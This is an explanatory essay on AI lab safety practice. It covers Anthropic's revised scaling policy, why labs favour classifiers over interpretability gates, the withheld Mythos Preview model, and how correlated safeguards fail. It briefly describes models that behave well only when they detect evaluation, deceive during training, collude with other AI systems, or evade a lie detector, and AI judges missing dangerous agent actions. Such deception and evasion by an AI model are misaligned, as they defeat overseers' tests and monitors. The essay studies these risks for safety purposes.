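Anthropic had practical reasons for avoiding fixed thresholds. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company said that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the old threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. It has since revised the definition of that threshold twice.

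### The argument from competition

Anthropic defends the rewrite as an answer to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all the leading developers do. If one pauses to add safeguards while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

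Suppose three labs share the market equally. If one careful lab supplied everyone, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1% a year, while either of the others would bring it to 3%. If the risk is proportional to market share, it is

$$\frac{1\% + 3\% + 3\%}{3} \approx 2.3\%$$

If the careful lab pauses and its customers move to the other two, the risk rises to 3%. But the pause might also lead the others to take more care, because they face less competition or more public pressure. If that lowered their risk from 3% to 2%, the total risk would be 2%, and the pause would have helped. With these invented numbers, the others need to become about 22% less dangerous for the pause to be worthwhile.

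The argument therefore depends on how rivals respond. Anthropic's policy emphasises the danger that rivals will carry on regardless. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that they sometimes copy a more responsible company, though a research programme is easier to copy than a pause. Any lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals can also make this argument, and most labs probably see themselves that way.

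Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. They apply mainly to a model capable enough to automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- If all its competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
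- If any competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

The third promise favours techniques that fit an existing pipeline. If a rival invented a better filter, Anthropic could probably copy it for about what the rival had paid. But copying a safer architecture that a rival had built its whole pipeline around would mean starting again from pretraining, and the higher cost could release Anthropic from the promise.

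### The critics' reply

thezvi concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. The company promises to make a good argument, and "They decide what is a good argument." The policy's rules on who decides largely support this. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors being just as dangerous, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Outside reviewers can publish their criticism but can't stop a release.

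*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, replies that the change is smaller than it looks. The company could always revise its policy, and earlier versions warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair point about the text, but it partly concedes the criticism. Readers had taken the earlier policy as a promise that would hold under pressure, and Anthropic rewrote it before the situation it feared had arisen.

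*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, takes a position between the two. It describes the roadmap and risk reports as valuable, though they rely largely on Anthropic's own account of itself, and says that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. The main concern it raises is that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything comparable.

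Later revisions have strengthened some oversight provisions and weakened others. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, the company stopped promising to show the complete reports to all staff with ordinary clearance, and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees.

Anthropic slowed down in November, although nothing in the policy is known to have forced it to. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a different account from TechCrunch, that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least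 six weeks, from November to January. Either delay would be a real sacrifice for a company in a race, and more than one would expect from a strict reading of the collective action argument.

But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume whenever it chooses. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, and wants laws that would slow every leading developer. He outlines five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced models. Such laws could remove the competitive reason for weak promises. They would also make tests and audits more important, and labs have so far found it much easier to present classifiers in these than to explain a model's internal reasoning.

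## Are the disruptive techniques neglected, or not ready?

At least three things could explain why labs run classifiers on their products but have no interpretability gates. Labs may favour techniques that fit their pipelines. They may leave out gates, verified models and safer architectures because these don't work well enough yet. Or they may respond mainly to what customers, recruits and auditors can see. All three explanations predict much the same pattern today, so distinguishing them requires cases where a technique changed.

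### What each explanation predicts

A technique can improve without becoming easier to fit into a lab's pipeline. For instance, an architecture might become easier to inspect but still require the lab to repeat pretraining. A technique can also become easier to fit without working any better, as when engineers move an existing check to a more convenient stage.

| Explanation | The technique improves but is no easier to fit | The technique is easier to fit but no better |
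|---|---|---|
| Fit | Labs still leave it out | Labs adopt it |
| Readiness | Labs adopt it once it is good enough | Labs still leave it out |
| Visibility | Labs adopt it if outsiders notice the improvement | No change, unless its use also becomes easier to see |

Several cases suggest that labs adopt techniques because they fit existing pipelines. Facebook's programmers began fixing most of the bugs Infer reported once the reports appeared during code review, though the analysis itself hadn't changed. Direct preference optimisation did about as well as RLHF with a much simpler training setup, and projects too small for RLHF adopted it. Filtering the pretraining data takes little compute and did well in tests, but labs seem to rely on it less than on classifiers, which they can still adjust after launch. Labs also adopted model organisms, which fit into their evaluations, even though a deliberately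 misaligned model looks bad to outsiders.

Other cases suggest that disruptive techniques are not ready. The compute that Anthropic's classifiers needed fell sharply while their place in the pipeline stayed the same, and the company extended them to more kinds of misuse. AI made formal proofs much easier to produce, but Anthropic has used them on software libraries and not on Claude, because nobody can formally specify what makes an answer harmless. Weight-sparse transformers made small models easier to understand, but such models take far too much compute to be practical products. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra are right, OpenAI accepted a new architecture once it made the model better, which a strong bias towards techniques that fit the existing pipeline would have prevented.

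Visibility to outsiders explains fewer of the techniques. Anthropic lacked a simple check that could have caught its accidental training on the chain of thought, and no outsider could have seen whether the check existed. That fits the explanation, but Anthropic may also have just overlooked the check. Visibility better explains promises made to outsiders, such as the monitors and auditors in the White House Accord.

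Two of the most important cases don't show whether labs choose techniques because they fit existing pipelines or because they are ready. Activation probes became more accurate and easier to fit into those pipelines at around the same time. Interpretability tools improved between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 5 without becoming a requirement for release. We would expect that if adoption depends on fit, but also if it depends on readiness, as long as nobody knows how often the tools are wrong.

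On this evidence, the best explanation for why labs don't sell verified or sparse models is that the techniques aren't ready. Whether a technique fits a lab's pipeline better explains how labs have treated data filtering. It also better explains why release gates lack parts that need no new science, such as a rule delaying release while staff investigate a worrying result.

### Techniques improve when labs use them

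It is hard to separate whether a technique fits a lab's pipeline from whether it is ready, because labs put more engineering into the techniques they use. Suppose two techniques each miss half of the failures they are meant to catch, and only one fits the pipeline. A lab adopts that one, and its engineers cut the miss rate by a fifth each year. After five years it misses 16% of failures, while the other still misses 50%. The unused technique is then not ready, even though the two started out equally good.

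Classifiers and probes had this kind of help because labs needed them to work on real traffic. But more effort doesn't always produce a working technique. Researchers have put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders, yet Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that a vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked better for steering Sonnet 4.5. The team also saw no sign that models designed to be interpretable would become cheap enough for frontier use. It made this forecast in 2025, when it had just moved to a different kind of work, but it had spent much of the previous year on sparse autoencoders.

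A fairer comparison would give a disruptive technique several years of the engineering that classifiers have had. LawZero and Guide Labs are trying something like this outside the large labs, presumably with far less compute.

### The model Anthropic held back

Labs do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. In the clearest case, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally. Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a lab initially kept from the public altogether. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 because it didn't know what the model might do, whereas Anthropic was concerned about a specific danger.

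Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes that danger. In a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value, since it sets the price, but it also gave up any revenue from selling the model to the public.

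Anthropic states in the model's system card that its decision to hold the model back did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz finds it alarming that the policy failed to flag the risk, and somewhat reassuring that the company held the model back anyway. The decision shows that executives can stop a release when the evidence is strong enough, even when no rule requires it.

This is evidence against any version of the fit explanation in which labs refuse everything expensive, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they avoid redesign. From the start, Anthropic said general access to such models would depend on safeguards that detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try these safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. Fable 5, with its broader classifiers, followed nine weeks later.

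Anthropic accepted many false alarms to make that release possible. It also began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, to study attacks that unfold over many requests. The company lost some goodwill over these measures, but they all belong to the last stage of the pipeline.

A lab also loses less from a delay than it seems to. While the public waited, Anthropic used Mythos Preview heavily for coding and generating data, and its partners used it too. A few executives can impose a delay and end it whenever they like, while a new architecture occupies most technical teams for months. Anthropic showed the same preference for less disruptive measures in its security work, where it put off isolated networks in favour of ordinary repairs, and in its November slowdown, when it postponed new models without announcing a redesign.

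The closest thing to a counterexample came in the month when Anthropic froze its training environments and rebuilt the system behind them. The redesign was substantial, but it stayed within post-training and repaired a fault in a process the company already used.

Still, the Mythos Preview case doesn't show whether labs neglect disruptive techniques because they don't fit the pipeline or because they aren't ready. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Nobody had a way to remove the hacking ability without damaging that general skill, so Anthropic didn't pass over a workable redesign. Its choice shows that labs will delay a product more readily than redesign it, but perhaps only because delay works and they have no redesign that does.

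### Three safeguards with a shared weakness

Even if labs choose the techniques that work, relying only on ones that fit the same pipeline is a problem if those techniques fail together. Suppose a lab has three safeguards and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If every failure has the same cause, all three fail together 10% of the time, so the second and third safeguards add no protection.

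Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Let $s$ be the chance that a shared cause defeats all three safeguards at once, and $q$ the chance that each fails on its own otherwise. Then

$$P(\text{all three fail}) = s + (1-s)\,q^3$$

If $s$ is 1%, $q$ must be about 9.1% for each safeguard to fail 10% of the time overall. The chance that all three fail is then 1.1%, about 11 times what it would be if they failed independently, even though the shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each safeguard's failures.

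If $s$ is 5%, the three fail together about 5% of the time. If the lab replaces one of them with an unrelated safeguard that fails 30% of the time, the chance of a joint failure falls to about 1.6%. So a technique that fails three times as often can be the better addition, which is the best argument for developing disruptive techniques before they are as reliable as the ones labs already use.

A model that behaves well only when it recognises that someone is judging it could do well in preference fine-tuning and then pass a behavioural test for the same reason.

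### How far the techniques overlap

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Four of the techniques are RLHF, its AI-feedback variant, debate and Bengio's Scientist AI. The fifth is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant and not just the supervisor's mistakes. The sixth, representation engineering, finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, much like steering. The seventh is iterated amplification, in which a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, a new model learns to reproduce the combined result, and the process repeats.

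The table shows which techniques each condition threatens. A question mark means that Dung and Mai consider the answer unclear or give conflicting answers.

| Condition | RLHF | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't or can't pay a safety tax | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
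| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Models become deceptive early in training | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | ? |
| AI systems collude with each other | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | ? |
| Narrow training makes a model broadly misaligned | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
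| Models generalise dangerously from safety training | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

All five conditions that threaten RLHF also threaten AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation, so a lab that used all three would have no safeguard that clearly withstands any of them. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the pipeline, because all three techniques adjust a pretrained model and depend on someone being able to judge its answers. Scientist AI avoids most of these problems but would probably be much less capable than an ordinary model, so developers have a strong incentive not to use it.

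Sustaining techniques don't have to share the same weaknesses. Representation engineering fits the usual pipeline and requires little compute, but only two of the conditions threaten it. A lab could therefore diversify a good deal without a new architecture. If representation engineering and debate are compatible, using both would cover every condition except dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai want labs to study that combination, and they suggest publicly funded projects for Scientist AI, since labs are unlikely to pay for it.

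Their analysis is limited because they reasoned about the conditions instead of running experiments, and because counting conditions gives a likely one the same weight as a remote one. One of the seven conditions, the safety tax, has more to do with whether anyone will use a technique than with whether it works. They also left out monitoring and safety evaluations, so labs' defences as a whole are more varied than the table suggests.

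Experiments on simpler systems support the basic worry. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Both judges missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a judge was paired with fixed rules instead, their errors were close to independent.

Knight and Leveson found decades ago that people who wrote programs independently from the same specification made many of the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and a million random test inputs. The programs again shared many failures, often where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. However, letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Overlapping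 safeguards can still be well worth having, even if they prevent fewer failures than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest.

The overlap may grow as AI improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model judging other models favours those that resemble it. Labs increasingly use their own models to grade training, write classifier examples and review transcripts, so a blind spot in one model could affect several safeguards.

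### The case for cheap techniques everywhere

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, defends working on safety techniques that labs will readily use. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that a leading lab can develop safety measures that take few resources and let it stay competitive, and then get other labs to adopt them. He thinks a small sacrifice for safety can bring a large benefit. His wife is Anthropic's president and a co-founder, so he has a large financial stake in the company, but his argument can be judged separately from that stake.

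Suppose five labs each create a 2% risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 10%. An easy-to-adopt technique that cuts the risk by a fifth at all five labs would lower the total to about 8%. An ambitious technique that cuts the risk by four-fifths would lower the total to about 8.4% if one lab adopted it, and to about 6.8% if two did. The ambitious technique would therefore reduce the total more only if someone could persuade a second lab to use it.

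Karnofsky also thinks fairly simple measures may only need to work for a while. If these measures keep AI systems of roughly human ability under control, labs could use those systems to do the equivalent of millions of person-years of work in a few months, some of it on better safety techniques. He rates humanity's handling of AI close to zero out of ten but puts the odds of a good outcome at about even.

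The main difficulty with this plan is that the labs could all fail in the same way. If every lab copies the same measure, one attack or kind of deception could defeat it at all of them. If the simple measures failed, they would also have failed to make the AI systems doing the safety research trustworthy.

Someone can support simple techniques without relying on only one kind. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. He also wants a portfolio of different methods that each add some confidence. By the arithmetic above, such a portfolio is most useful if its methods fail for different reasons.

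### Has pragmatism narrowed the field?

Critics think the preference for practical work has already made safety research much less varied. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, makes this argument in *What just happened?* (2026). Around 2018, researchers justified RLHF as a first step towards methods such as debate and iterated amplification, which were meant for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, "this next thing never came". Instead, labs improved RLHF and used AI models for more of the judging. In his view, much of what they called alignment research became hard to distinguish from making better products.

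Ngo is right that labs took the step that fitted their pipelines, and in Dung and Mai's table that step has all of RLHF's weaknesses and one more. But his historical account doesn't show that the alternatives would have worked. Dung and Mai know of no leading model trained by iterated amplification, which they attribute to the cost of having a person break up every task. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

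The argument over interpretability is similar. Google DeepMind favours measurable tasks partly because researchers can easily fool themselves without them. It wants most work to pay off within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that very powerful AI arrives in two to five years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen metric. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges part of this problem, noting that a lie detector that catches only open admissions could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception.

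The team calls fully reverse-engineering networks one bet among several and doesn't ask everyone to abandon it. It advises the next researcher deciding what to work on. That advice can be right for each person and still leave the field too narrow if nearly everyone follows it, especially when labs and funders prefer the same projects. Ngo would rather researchers choose questions that reward deep study, and choose as if many others will copy them.

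After Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, complained that the company had trained away warning signs without understanding them. In the exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Drake Thomas of Anthropic rejected the idea that current alignment is meaningless but agreed that present methods would not be good enough for superintelligence. Anthropic says in the system card that its methods "could easily be inadequate" to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. Thomas and Soares both expect that labs will need better methods, but they disagree about how much labs can learn about a model from its good behaviour today, and so about how long labs can rely on the existing techniques.
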